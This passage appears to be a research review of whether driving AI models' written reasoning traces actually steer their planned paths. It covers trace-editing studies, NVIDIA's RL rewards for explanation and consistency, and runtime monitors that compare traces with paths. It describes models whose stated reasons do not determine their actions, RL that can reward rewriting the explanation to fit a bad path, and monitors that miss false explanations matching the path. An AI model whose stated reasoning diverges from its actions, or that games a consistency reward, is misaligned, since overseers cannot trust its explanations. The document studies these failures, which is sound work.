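Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Averaged over the two models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that changed the decision had about 3%. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path slightly less than paraphrasing it did. AutoVLA showed the same broad pattern on both datasets, so the choice of scenes probably doesn't explain it.

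In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, all three changes of decision moved the path, by 14–19% of the camera effect, but deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. A false sentence can therefore change the path, although the model produces much the same path with no text as with the original text.

Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decisions moved the end of its path by 2.1 m on average. How far the path would move if the model fully obeyed an edit depends on the edit. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared stops after about 17 m, while a car that carries on covers 60 m in six seconds, so fully obeying an edit from "stop" to "continue" would move the end of the path by 43 m. Obeying an edit from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move it by only a metre. The model may have obeyed the edit completely in a few scenes or shifted slightly in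 many. An average can't distinguish the two, so the 19% doesn't mean that the model follows 19% of edited decisions.

### What happens without planted text

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' own unedited text with their paths. They took every scene in which the model stated a move to the left or right, and checked on which side the path ended:

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Sideways gap between "left" and "right" paths |
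|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The gap is the distance between the median endpoints. For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the side no better than chance.

AutoVLA's text and path agree about 90% of the time, yet changing the decision in its text has little effect on the path. One likely reason is that AutoVLA receives a driving instruction in its input. An instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and a path to the left, even if the word has no influence on the path. Judged only by agreement, AutoVLA's explanations would rate far above Alpamayo 1.5's, but editing the decision has more effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path.

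The test may also underrate the Alpamayo models, whose sideways decisions include small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends left, a car can move half a metre to the right to pass a parked truck and still end up several metres to the left of where it was pointing. If bends in both directions are equally common, a model that carries out every nudge could score about 50%. Half-metre nudges should still separate the median endpoints for left and right by about a metre, and the observed gap for Alpamayo 1.5 was only a centimetre. But with 155 scenes and endpoints spread over many metres, noise could hide a one-metre difference. Measuring the path from the centre of the lane would show whether the models carry out their nudges.

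In another test, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images instead of the text. They erased the object the model had named as its reason from every camera view, then had the model write a new trace and produce a new path. They chose an editing program that also removes shadows and reflections, so that erasing a car would also erase the glow of its brake lights. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

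None of the new traces described the erased object as present. This is encouraging evidence about hallucination, since a model that writes habitual phrases regardless of the scene would sometimes have kept mentioning the missing truck. The result doesn't show that whatever the model named next was there.

The path did not always follow the new trace. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the edited images, it wrote that the car should nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected all of these cases by hand but don't report in how many the path and trace disagreed, so the example shows only that such failures occur.

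### A test in which contradictory text had almost no effect

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found even less influence. In a scene where a car accelerates straight through a green light, the researchers replaced the model's trace with each of five incompatible ones in turn. In one, a pedestrian is approaching the crossing and the car should be careful. In another, the light has turned red and the car must brake at once. In the other three, the car should accelerate hard, turn left or turn right. The car's path would differ widely across the five traces if the text determined it.

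They repeated this with the camera input, the motion history or both hidden from the model. The effects below are their own visual judgements, with OpenREAD, another driving model, alongside Alpamayo 1.5:

| Other inputs available | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and motion history | No effect | No effect |
| Cameras only | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | No effect | Some effect |
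| Neither | No effect | Clear effect |

When Chembu and colleagues removed the reasoning text and left the other inputs in place, Alpamayo 1.5's path still closely matched the human driver's, while OpenREAD's differed slightly. They conclude that these models produce their reasoning alongside the path instead of using it to choose the path.

For Alpamayo 1.5, this conflicts with the 14–19% that Manalu and colleagues measured. It also conflicts with *VLADriveBench* (2026), another study that edited driving models' reasoning. *VLADriveBench* describes the link between text and action as tight enough in Alpamayo 1.5 for errors in the text to affect the car's movements, but as loose in ORION.

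The larger experiment, by Manalu and colleagues, deserves more weight. Chembu and colleagues tested the injected traces on a single scene, where a green light and an open junction left little doubt about what to do. A half-metre shift would also be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long. Their images came from nuScenes, a dataset recorded with different cars and cameras from NVIDIA's, whereas Manalu and colleagues used data in the Alpamayo models' native format.

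The bottom row of the table is also suspicious. Without images or motion history, the text was the only information about the scene, yet five contradictory texts made no difference to Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA designed the path component to read the text, so the injected traces may not have reached it in this experiment. Manalu and colleagues checked for this kind of fault by feeding the model's own trace back in through the same procedure before trying any edits.

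In the rest of *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in 850 scenes, such as whether removing a parked car would change what the driver did. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, compared with 71% for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family NVIDIA built Alpamayo on. Guessing would score about 46%. A score this far below chance suggests that many of Alpamayo's answers failed because of their format, since the marking program counted unreadable answers as wrong. Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the predicted paths ($r = -0.1$).

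They also described a change to the scene in words, such as the light turning red, and asked the models for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% and changed meaningfully in the right direction in 17%. However, the images still showed the original scene, so keeping the original path was consistent with the camera input.

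### The same architecture before and after RL

If Manalu and colleagues are right that only Alpamayo 1.5 had RL, the other Alpamayo model is a rare example of imitation alone. From that model to Alpamayo 1.5, the effect of swapping in another scene's decision rose from 0.07 m to 0.48 m, and the effect of negating the decision rose from 0.10 m to 0.60 m. The effect of a rewrite rose less, from 0.48 m to 0.64 m.

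The SFT-only model responded strongly to only one way of changing the decision. Unfamiliar wording could explain its weak response to negation, which uses a fixed template, but not its weak response to swaps, which use sentences the model wrote for other scenes. But a swapped sentence may mention something that isn't in the scene. If the new sentence is about keeping a distance from the vehicle in front and the road ahead is empty, it makes sense for the model to ignore it. A rewrite usually keeps the object and changes what the car does about it, so the false decision is more believable.

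On that reading, Alpamayo 1.5 acts more readily on text that the images don't support. *VLADriveBench* describes this as a trade-off, because a closer link between text and action makes explanations more faithful but also lets reasoning errors affect how the car drives. For example, a hallucinated object could make the car brake.

*Alpamayo-R1* doesn't establish how NVIDIA trained the released models. The paper's RL experiments use a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and NVIDIA only promises in it to release models later, so the company could have released Alpamayo-R1 without RL. Chembu and colleagues also describe Alpamayo 1.5 as trained with RL, but they cite the Alpamayo-R1 paper for the details, so they don't confirm what changed between the releases. If NVIDIA also changed the training data, RL may not explain all of the difference.

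RL did not visibly improve agreement between the stated direction and the path, which was 49% for the SFT-only model and 46% for the RL-trained model, though there are doubts about this measure. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. *Drive the Thoughts* calls the Alpamayo family the common testbed for research on driving explanations, which means that much of what is known about driving models' reasoning depends on how one company trained its models.

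### Should a driver believe the text or the cameras?

A planted sentence may have little effect on a driving model's actions because the model is driving safely, just as a good driver brakes for a crossing pedestrian even if a passenger says "the road is clear."

The paraphrase control doesn't rule out this objection, because a paraphrase never contradicts the images. Blanking the cameras doesn't rule it out either, because a good driver should react far more to losing sight of the road than to one false sentence. An effect of 19% on that scale is about what we would expect if the objection were right.

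Deleting the text is more informative, since an empty trace contradicts nothing. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed no more after deletion than after a paraphrase, so in most scenes the path seems not to need the text. Comparing the path with text the model wrote itself also avoids the problem. This includes the directions it stated while viewing the real images and the new text it wrote from edited images after an object was removed. If the path disagrees with either, we can't explain the mismatch as a sensible refusal to believe someone else's false statement. But these comparisons test whether the path agrees with the text, not whether the text influences the path, and they have the weaknesses described above.

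Hiding the cameras removes the better evidence, so the text should matter more. A driver who couldn't see and was told that the light had turned red should brake. With the cameras hidden, OpenREAD's path did respond to the text, which suggests that camera input normally outweighs it. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not respond, but that result comes from the one scene in which the injected text may never have reached the path component. Input without camera images is also far outside anything in the models' training data.

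A better test would use scenes where the images allow more than one reasonable choice. For example, a car behind a stopped van might wait or go round it. Researchers could run the model many times on the same scene, collect a reasoning trace for each choice, and swap the traces between runs. The model would have written both traces, and both would fit the images. If the car waited with its original trace but went round the van with the swapped one, the trace would be influencing the model's choice.

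Even if the objection is correct, it justifies only the driving, not the explanation. If camera input always overrides the stated reasoning, the sentence "I stopped for the pedestrian" did not cause the car to stop. The sentence may still be accurate, because the camera images of the pedestrian can cause both the sentence and the braking.

### How traces could improve driving without steering it

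Training on traces can change how a model processes images. The language model has to pick out the pedestrian in the picture to predict the word "pedestrian", and training strengthens the internal signals that help it do so. Alpamayo-R1's path component can read those signals directly, as well as the text, so it may produce a better path around the pedestrian even if it doesn't use the word. NVIDIA keeps the path component's training from changing the language model, so during this stage the language model learns about scenes by predicting the tokens of the traces and of the recorded paths.

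A trace also supplies information that a recorded path lacks. When the path shows a car braking, the cause could be a red light, a cyclist or a slowing car, and the trace specifies one of them. Even a correct description of the manoeuvre hints at which features of the scene matter. This fits NVIDIA's finding that lists of manoeuvres gave just over half of the gain on hard scenes.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving, suggests that written reasoning may be most useful as a "training-time scaffold". It describes models that learn from written reasoning and later drive with shorter text or none. One of them, OneVL, replaces the written reasoning with six internal vectors. It scored 88.84 on a planning test and took 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 and 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote its reasoning out. The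 scores are too close to show an improvement, but leaving out the written reasoning did not lower the score.

Text could also help by giving the model more computation, whatever the words mean, because each extra token adds a round of processing whose results the path component can use. Alpamayo-R1 provides weak evidence for this. Deleting its text moved the path 0.22 m more than paraphrasing it did, while replacing the text with filler of the same length moved the path only 0.03 m more than paraphrasing did. Alpamayo 1.5 shows no such pattern, so extra computation is at most part of the explanation.

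There is little evidence on whether driving gets worse without the reasoning text. When Chembu and colleagues removed it, Alpamayo 1.5 drove no worse, but they tried this in only one scene, where the car only had to continue through a green light. Manalu and colleagues used hundreds of scenes but recorded how far the path moved, not whether it moved towards or away from the human driver's path. NVIDIA could test this by removing the text at test time from the model that scored 0.868 m on hard scenes and measuring the error again. If the error stayed near 0.868 m, that would mean the benefit came from training. If it rose towards 0.994 m, that would mean the model needs to write something before it drives. The answer also matters in practice, because writing the text takes about 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs for each decision.

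## Training and checking methods that reduce the failures

After SFT, NVIDIA trains its driving model with reinforcement learning (RL) that scores both the model's explanation and its path. Other developers mix imitation with RL, replace sentences with short codes for driving actions, or compare the text with the path while the car is driving. Each method addresses only some of the four limits on NVIDIA's list.

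### How NVIDIA rewards an explanation and a path

For each scene, the model in *Alpamayo-R1* generates several rollouts, each with its own trace and path. Every rollout receives three scores:

- Reasoning: a critic, which is a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 or NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason, grades the trace from 0 to 5. It receives the latest camera images, the trace from the training data and the model's own trace. A 5 means that the behaviour and its causes fully agree with the training trace, a 3 that the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 0 that the trace is unrelated or opposite.
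- Consistency: a program converts the path into basic manoeuvres and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the trace. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering. Otherwise it is 0, including when the program can't find a recognised decision in the text.
- Path quality: a penalty grows with the path's distance from the human driver's, with collisions and with jerky motion.

NVIDIA justifies the critic by arguing that models can often judge reasoning well even when they are poor at producing it.

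Suppose two rollouts at a stop sign have the same correct trace, in which the car slows, stops and then accelerates. In the first rollout, the path halts partway and never resumes, while in the second, the car stops and moves off again. The figures and weights below are invented. The total is a fifth of the grade, plus the consistency reward, minus the path penalty.

| | Contradictory rollout | Consistent rollout |
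|---|---|---|
| Grade for the trace | 5 | 5 |
| Consistency reward | 0 | 1 |
| Path penalty | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total reward | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Advantage (total minus the average of 1.1) | −0.7 | +0.7 |

NVIDIA's version of GRPO doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. It turns the advantages $A_i$ into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta A_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta A_j}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the best rollouts. With $\beta = 1$, the contradictory rollout has a weight of 0.20 and the consistent one 0.80. Equal weights would leave the model unchanged on average, so these unequal weights make the consistent rollout more probable and the contradictory one less probable.

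If the grade were the only reward, both rollouts would score 1.0, and training would not reinforce the path that matches the text more than the other.

The method takes a lot of compute because each update requires new rollouts and calls to the critic. NVIDIA therefore used a smaller set of scenes for RL. About half were scenes where the model's most probable rollouts did not have the highest rewards, and the rest were chosen at random.

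### Results of the RL stage

NVIDIA tested different combinations of rewards on the model with 0.5 billion parameters. These are the results for the most likely of six rollouts per scene:

| Training | Average path error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| RL, reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| RL, reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
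| RL, reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the grade rose sharply but the text and path agreed less often. NVIDIA interprets this as fluent explanation that is no longer connected to the driving. Agreement could also fall if the text improved and the path didn't. For example, the SFT model might write that it will keep its lane at some roadworks, and do so, when it should nudge right. The text and path agree, but both are wrong. If RL then corrects only the text, the explanation is better but the rollout counts as inconsistent.

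Adding the consistency reward cut the path error by 27 cm compared with the reasoning reward alone. The error could fall even if the model doesn't use its text to choose the path, because the critic rewards text that matches the recorded decision and the consistency reward favours a path that matches the text. Together they favour a path that matches the recorded decision.

The safety reward helped driving most clearly, reducing close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%. Consistency got slightly worse, by 0.02, and so did path error, by 2 cm, but NVIDIA gives no error bars, so these differences may be noise.

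### Agreement without dependence

The same critic supplied the reward during training and graded the finished model, so some of the rise from 3.1 to 4.5 may come from wording that the critic happens to score highly. The critic also compares each trace with a label, and GPT-5 wrote most of the labels. A model that reproduces a labelling error can get full marks, so this kind of RL doesn't fix the first limit, noise in the training data.

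*Drive the Thoughts* describes a human evaluation of Alpamayo models by Foutter and colleagues (2026), in which RL often improved the paths while the reasoning traces stayed the same or got worse.

The consistency score has a similar weakness, because the same kind of rule-based matching serves as both reward and test. *Drive the Thoughts* rebuilt NVIDIA's matching program from its published description and tried it on 100 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. The program caught only 9 of the 26 pairs that human annotators considered inconsistent, and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 74. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, the program's total of 78 consistent pairs was close to the annotators' 74. NVIDIA's original program may be more accurate than this reconstruction. If Alpamayo 1.5 was trained against a similar program, its remaining mismatches are also likely to be ones that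 such a program misses.

A model can also earn the consistency reward by changing only its text. Suppose the path still halts partway at the stop sign, but the trace now states that the car will stop and stay there. If the critic gives this trace a 2, the total is 0.4 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.8, twice the reward of the contradictory rollout, although the car drives just as badly. The fully correct rollout still scores 1.8, but a model that seldom finds it will learn to describe its bad path accurately.

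That would make the explanation more accurate, but it wouldn't make the path depend on the explanation. Researchers have to edit the trace to test whether the path depends on it. Manalu and colleagues did this and found that Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more to changed decisions than the SFT-only model did. NVIDIA's table doesn't include such a test. The RL works on the path tokens, but a separate component produces the path on the road, so gains in the tokens may not fully carry over to that path.

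The RL stage therefore improves measured consistency (the fourth limit) and probably helps with grounding (the third), since the critic gives lower scores to traces that miss the labelled causes. There is little evidence about generalisation. NVIDIA's test clips came from regions left out of training, but they went through the same labelling process and covered the same range of scenarios.

### When to stop SFT and start RL

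RL starts from whatever model SFT has produced. Chu and colleagues found that RL could fail after no SFT and also after too much. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared two starting points for RL, a model after one pass over the expert data and the best SFT checkpoint they found by trying different learning rates and numbers of passes. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for maths and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for tool use, with DeepSeek-R1 as the expert for both.

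The table also includes RL without SFT and two versions of CHORD, the paper's own method. AMC is a set of competition problems easier than AIME, and the tool-use test checks whether a model calls software functions correctly.

| Training | AMC | AIME24 | AIME25 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| One pass of SFT | 42.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
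| Best SFT | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 | 69.8 |
| RL only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| One pass of SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 77.2 |
| Best SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, decreasing imitation | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, weighted tokens | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

RL on maths did better when it started from the stronger checkpoint, but on tool use the checkpoint's score did not predict the result after RL. One pass of SFT made the model much worse at tool use than the original, yet RL then raised its score to 77.2, slightly higher than RL reached from a checkpoint that started at 69.8. RL without any SFT reached 77.1, so the demonstrations added almost nothing to the final score.

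Answer length helps explain the difference. After one pass of SFT, the average maths answer was 9,966 tokens, longer than the expert's 6,132. RL then cut it to 1,322, close to the 1,423 of the model that was never trained on the expert's answers. RL had apparently undone most of the imitation, and the two models' AMC scores were almost the same. When RL started from the best checkpoint, the model's answers stayed longer (4,830 tokens) and it kept more of the expert's skill in maths.

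So a developer can't choose a checkpoint by its SFT score alone. Running RL from several checkpoints and comparing the results is safer, but it repeats an expensive stage of training.

### Mixing imitation and RL

CHORD avoids a single switch from SFT to RL by minimising both losses at once:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

In this notation, SFT followed by RL means setting $\mu$ to 1 and then to 0. In the first version of CHORD, Zhang and colleagues lower $\mu$ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 updates. In the second, they keep $\mu$ small and constant, and multiply the SFT loss on each token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the expert's token.

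This weighting resembles Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies the loss by $p$. If training treats the weight as a fixed number, the push on the token's logit is $p(1-p)^2$, compared with $p(1-p)$ under Dynamic Fine-Tuning:

| Probability of the expert's token | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | CHORD, weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

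The two methods differ mainly in how they treat tokens the model already predicts with confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcing these tokens made the model overconfident, so it explored fewer solutions during RL. They also criticise weighting by $p$ for ignoring new but improbable tokens, yet their own weight gives such tokens almost the same small update. An important fact that the model doesn't know would be hard to learn with either method.

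The weighted version scored 4.1 points higher on AMC and 4.9 higher on MMLU-Pro than RL from the best SFT checkpoint, with answers about half as long. The gains on AIME were only about one point, or a third of a problem per run. The version with decreasing imitation improved on the maths tests but scored 8 points lower on MMLU-Pro, so phasing out imitation smoothly isn't enough to protect general ability.

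CHORD addresses generalisation, the second limit. It needs expert data throughout RL, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings can vary between tasks. They measured correct answers and length, but did not measure whether the traces were true or whether the answers depended on them.

### A software error in the comparison

Many papers claim that mixing SFT and RL beats running SFT first and then RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces much of the claimed advantage to a bug that weakened the SFT baseline.

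To save memory, developers often split a batch of examples into smaller groups, add up the gradients and update the model once. An error in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, silently dropped some of the middle groups when the optimiser ran on the CPU. If only the first and last of eight groups counted, for example, each update would ignore three-quarters of its data. The error affected three popular training packages built on DeepSpeed, one of which, OpenRLHF, also weighted the losses of different groups incorrectly.

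Fixing the DeepSpeed error closed most of the gap. With both errors corrected, SFT followed by RL beat all five mixed methods in the comparison on tasks like those in training, and matched or beat them on out-of-distribution tasks. The experiments trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on maths data.

CHORD's advantage may still be real, since Zhang and colleagues used different models and their baselines may have worked properly. But their gains are modest enough that a faulty baseline could explain them, so an independent rerun with corrected software would be valuable. The bug could also have affected other studies that use SFT as a baseline, including comparisons with RL.

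The finding makes the simple two-stage method more attractive to developers. The method adds no work beyond checking the software, but it does not address the other three limits.

### Short codes in place of sentences

Another approach changes the form of the trace. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a driving model that writes two to six codes from a fixed vocabulary before it produces a path. For a right turn with a pedestrian nearby, the codes might mean "prepare for right turn", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard". The codes stay in the model's context while it produces the path.

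XPeng trained on about 3.6 million examples, including 200,000 labelled by people. For most of the rest, a program first extracts the car's movements from the recording. Several vision-language models then suggest reasons for those movements, and the reason with the most agreement becomes part of the label. Because the models are given what the car did, the labels still contain hindsight. Agreement between the models may remove isolated mistakes, but not mistakes they share.

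The table gives the average error along the road over six seconds for ordinary driving, and the sideways error after six seconds for lane changes:

| What the model writes before the path | Error along the road, ordinary driving | Sideways error, lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.65 m | 1.62 m |
| Full sentences | 1.44 m | 0.77 m |
| Compact tokens without reason–action labels | 1.37 m | 0.71 m |
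| XPeng's action codes | 1.32 m | 0.65 m |

Most of the gain in lane changes also appeared with sentences instead of codes, so the codes themselves account for little of it. XPeng's full model also processes reasoning and path in partly separate layers, which may explain some of its lead over the other versions.

The size of the lane-change improvement is uncertain too. In a separate experiment, the baseline has the same four error figures, but the action codes reduce the sideways error only to 1.21 m, or 1.11 m with extra navigation data. XPeng warns against comparing the two experiments because they use different test sets, but that difference makes the identical baselines hard to explain.

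Speed is the more convincing advantage. The model has 83 milliseconds to plan each path. XPeng estimates that producing the codes takes at most 39–66 milliseconds, depending on input length, while producing an 80-token explanation takes 279–307 milliseconds.

The codes should make mismatches easier to detect, because each has a defined meaning for the car's movement. But *XCoT-VLA* does not measure consistency or test how changing a code affects the path. During SFT, the path component receives the correct codes from the training labels, but on the road it receives codes the model generates. If it learns to rely on the codes, a wrong one could produce a wrong path, as in Ortega and colleagues' account of a model that treats its own unsupported statements as true.

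The codes also give a reader less to check. "Yield to hazard" doesn't identify the hazard, so it is harder to tell whether the model has invented one.

### Reasoning with possible paths

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025) remove words from the reasoning. Their model, LCDrive, proposes one second of driving in the same tokens it uses for its final path. It then predicts, as internal vectors, where other road users will be, and proposes the next second. It works through five seconds of driving this way, twice, before choosing a path.

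In SFT, LCDrive learns from proposals by an earlier version of itself and from recordings of what other road users did. RL then rewards only the accuracy of the final path. These are the main results:

| Reasoning before the path | Average path error | Off the road within 5 seconds | Collision within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 m | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Text | 1.65 m | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| LCDrive, SFT only | 1.67 m | 3.5% | 1.6% |
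| LCDrive, with RL | 1.63 m | 3.3% | 0.8% |

The text model, from NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 team, was trained on over 100 times as much driving data but had no RL in this comparison, so each model had an advantage.

In Tan and colleagues' own breakdown, the text model had a lower error than LCDrive in 9 of the 15 types of scenario, although they claim that LCDrive did better in all of them. The text model's error was much lower when another car cut in (1.88 m compared with 2.39 m). Averaged over the 14 special scenarios, both models had an error of about 1.78 m. LCDrive's lower overall error comes from general driving, which makes up 30% of the test clips.

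Some evidence suggests that the reasoning tokens help the model plan. In versions that received the true positions of other road users, RL reduced the error from 1.27 m to 1.20 m for a model with the step-by-step proposals, but brought no improvement for a model without them. However, nobody edited the proposals to see whether the final path changed. The final path also doesn't have to follow either proposal, so the model can still propose one plan and output another.

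Using action tokens prevents one kind of mismatch, where the words indicate left but the path goes right, but it also removes the explanation. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no easy way to turn its predictions about other road users into something a person can read. Training also requires the tracked positions of those road users, which are expensive to collect.

### Comparing the trace with the path while driving

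A developer can also leave the model as it is and check each output. *Drive the Thoughts* collected 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator. It set aside 50 pairs because the trace described the scene wrongly, proposed something unsafe or didn't make sense. In 26 of the remaining 100, the path didn't carry out the manoeuvre stated in the trace.

These cases are difficult to detect on a bend. In one scene, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The road curved right, so the car's path ended 6.58 m to the right of the direction it was facing. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car did move left, from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left.

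The researchers therefore gave a language model the trace, the path's coordinates and its position relative to the lane, and asked it to score their agreement. They compared this with NVIDIA's rule-based method, as rebuilt from its description, and with a version that left out the lane:

| Checking method | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
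| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without the lane | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The best method caught 81% of the mismatches and raised a false alarm in 5% of the consistent cases. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. The fixed rules are easily fast enough, but of the three models the researchers timed, only Jev came close to that speed. Jev picks an answer without writing any text, and its false-alarm rate was 30%.

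Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a system that checks ten plans a second, since it would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. With Qwen3.5-4B, acting only on two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

Mismatches are worth catching, because 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. With lane information, each of the four language models flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones. The researchers worked with recorded outputs, so they don't know whether responding to an alarm would have made the driving safer.

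Runtime checking addresses only the fourth limit, and it needs a detailed map as well as a fast model. It can't detect a false explanation that matches the path. If the model reports an obstacle that isn't there, writes that it will nudge left and then does so, the check will pass. Such errors may be common, since 43 of the 150 traces contained a claim that the camera images didn't support. However, the researchers chose scenes for variety, and ordinary driving may produce fewer errors. They removed these traces by hand before testing the monitors, which a car on the road would need to do automatically.
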